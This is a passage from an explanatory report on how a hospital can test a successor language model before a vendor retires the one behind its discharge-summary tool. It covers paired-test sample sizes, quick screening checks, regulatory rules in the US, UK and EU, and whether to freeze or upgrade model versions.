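The hospital can save effort by having both versions summarise the same records. Reviewers then read each record only once. Records on which both versions succeed, or both fail, reveal nothing about which is better, so the comparison depends on two numbers: the share of records on which only the new version makes a serious error (b) and the share on which only the old one does (c). The rise in the error rate is b − c, and the number of records needed is:

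n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

How much this saves depends on whether the versions fail on the same patients:

| How often the new version also fails where the old one did | Only new version fails (b) | Only old version fails (c) | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more often than elsewhere | 3.92% | 1.92% | 1,144 |
| Half the time | 3% | 1% | 783 |
| Always | 2% | 0% | 391 |

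In the worst case, the hospital needs about as many records as it would have needed documents per version, which still halves the reading. In the best case, it needs about a third as many. A typical test would then find about eight records on which only the new version failed. Six would be enough for a significant result if there were no records on which only the old version failed, because the probability that by chance all six would involve the same version is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%.

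The best case is unlikely. Both versions probably fail on some of the same difficult records, but the many changed answers in the study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou suggest that versions also fail on different ones. Planning for 800 to 1,100 records would be safer.

Random sampling adds to the differences between the old and new versions' outputs. A hospital can measure this effect by running the old version twice on the same records. If the two runs produce serious errors on different patients, a similar difference between the old and new versions is not evidence that the new model caused it.

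Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that the new version is safe. *Gemini migration guide* advises developers to switch once the new model "meets or exceeds" the old one's performance, and testing for that requires a different calculation. If both versions truly have a 2% rate, a hospital needs about 770 documents from each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of two percentage points or more. A test of 50 documents would almost always find no significant difference, even if the new version was worse.

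Small tests are still likely to catch frequent failures. If a new version leaves out the follow-up plan in one document out of ten, a sample of 30 documents has a 96% chance of including at least one such omission (1 − 0.9³⁰). It therefore makes sense for a hospital to start with about 30 records, including some of its longest and some with known traps such as a changed dose, and to review hundreds only if the new version passes.

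Language models can help with the larger test. Garcia and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) point out that a model judge can monitor a tool continuously and might detect a decline sooner than occasional planned reviews would. They warn, however, that validating such a judge takes a lot of work. The hospital should keep the judge's version fixed and have clinicians check some of the documents it passes.

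The hospital also has to generate the old version's documents while that version is still available. Google gave four weeks' notice before redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon. In two weeks, a hospital can have the old model summarise 783 records, though clinicians would need longer to review them. They can compare the stored summaries with the new version's later, without knowing which version wrote each one.

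### What regulators and journals ask for

In the US, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024.

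This procedure seems well suited to model retirement, since every vendor of a hosted model knows to expect it. But the plan has to describe specific changes, and a vendor can't say much about a successor that doesn't exist yet. The vendor could instead commit to a test, such as the paired comparison above with a fixed limit on serious errors. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept this for replacing a whole language model.

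The FDA also does not regulate many documentation tools. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, medical devices do not include software for administrative support, most software that stores and displays patient records, or software that supports a clinician's decisions in a way the clinician can independently review. Vendors of these tools can replace the model without asking the FDA. Whether a tool counts as a device depends on what it is meant to do, so one that suggests a diagnosis nobody has made is more likely to count than one that only drafts a note.

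In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England says that a product that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be a medical device. It also expects suppliers and the organisations that use their products to follow the NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, which require both to assess the risks before use and again when the system changes. An NHS hospital therefore has grounds to ask its supplier for a new safety assessment when the model behind a scribe is replaced.

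In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body checks devices in higher-risk classes before they go on sale, and the manufacturer needs its approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The EU's AI Act also requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A change doesn't count as one if the provider planned it and the first assessment covered it, much as in the American plans. The Act's rules for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet.

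These rules put duties on the company that sells the medical product, and none of them requires Google to keep a model available. The seller may have only weeks to replace a component it doesn't control.

The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline calls for the model's version. CHART, a 2025 guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, calls for the version identifier, the date of the model's release or last update, and the date of the queries. A study of discharge summaries would normally follow TRIPOD-LLM, but the query date is still worth reporting because it may be the only clue to which model answered when a provider redirects requests. Researchers should also name the service they used, because the same model name can refer to different models on the Gemini API and on Google Cloud. Most of the radiology papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed did not give even the exact version.

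### Freezing a version or upgrading promptly

The argument for freezing a model version is that a test result applies only to what the hospital tested. If clinicians have reviewed 800 summaries from one version and found an acceptable error rate, changing the model makes that result less relevant. Staff also learn a tool's weaknesses. A doctor who has learned that it often misses dose changes will check the doses, but may not think to check the allergies if an update introduces errors there.

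A hospital can keep a model unchanged indefinitely only if it runs the model itself. Open-weight models such as MedGemma make this possible, because nobody can withdraw a file the hospital has already downloaded. But the hospital then has to maintain its own computers, and the strongest models are not open-weight. Even an unchanged model can perform worse if doctors start to write longer notes or the record software changes its layout.

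The argument for upgrading quickly is that old models make avoidable errors. GPT-3.5-turbo's emergency department summaries contained far more inaccuracies than GPT-4's, and performance on long inputs has improved even faster in 2026. If a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a month and a new version would cut serious errors from 4% to 2%, each month of testing means 20 patients get a summary with a serious error that the new version would have avoided. Six months of testing could do more harm than the problems it is meant to find.

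The same calculation works in reverse if the new version is worse, and the hospital doesn't know in advance whether it will be. With current models, a new version is more likely to be better than worse. But the most likely failures are sudden and specific, such as a missing section or a setting that no longer works, and a small test can find these within days. That favours quickly checking every new version over switching automatically or keeping the old version for a long time.

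A hospital would do best to use exact version names instead of aliases, and to start testing a successor when it comes out rather than when the old version is about to retire. Gemini-2.0-flash-001 was available for more than seven months before gemini-1.5-pro-002 retired, which was plenty of time for a paired test. If the new version passes the quick check, the hospital can give it a small share of the work and compare the results before switching completely. Since May 2026, Google Cloud has offered a preview feature for AI agents that splits requests between an old and a new version. The clinicians who sign the documents should know when the change happens, so that they read the first few weeks' drafts more carefully.
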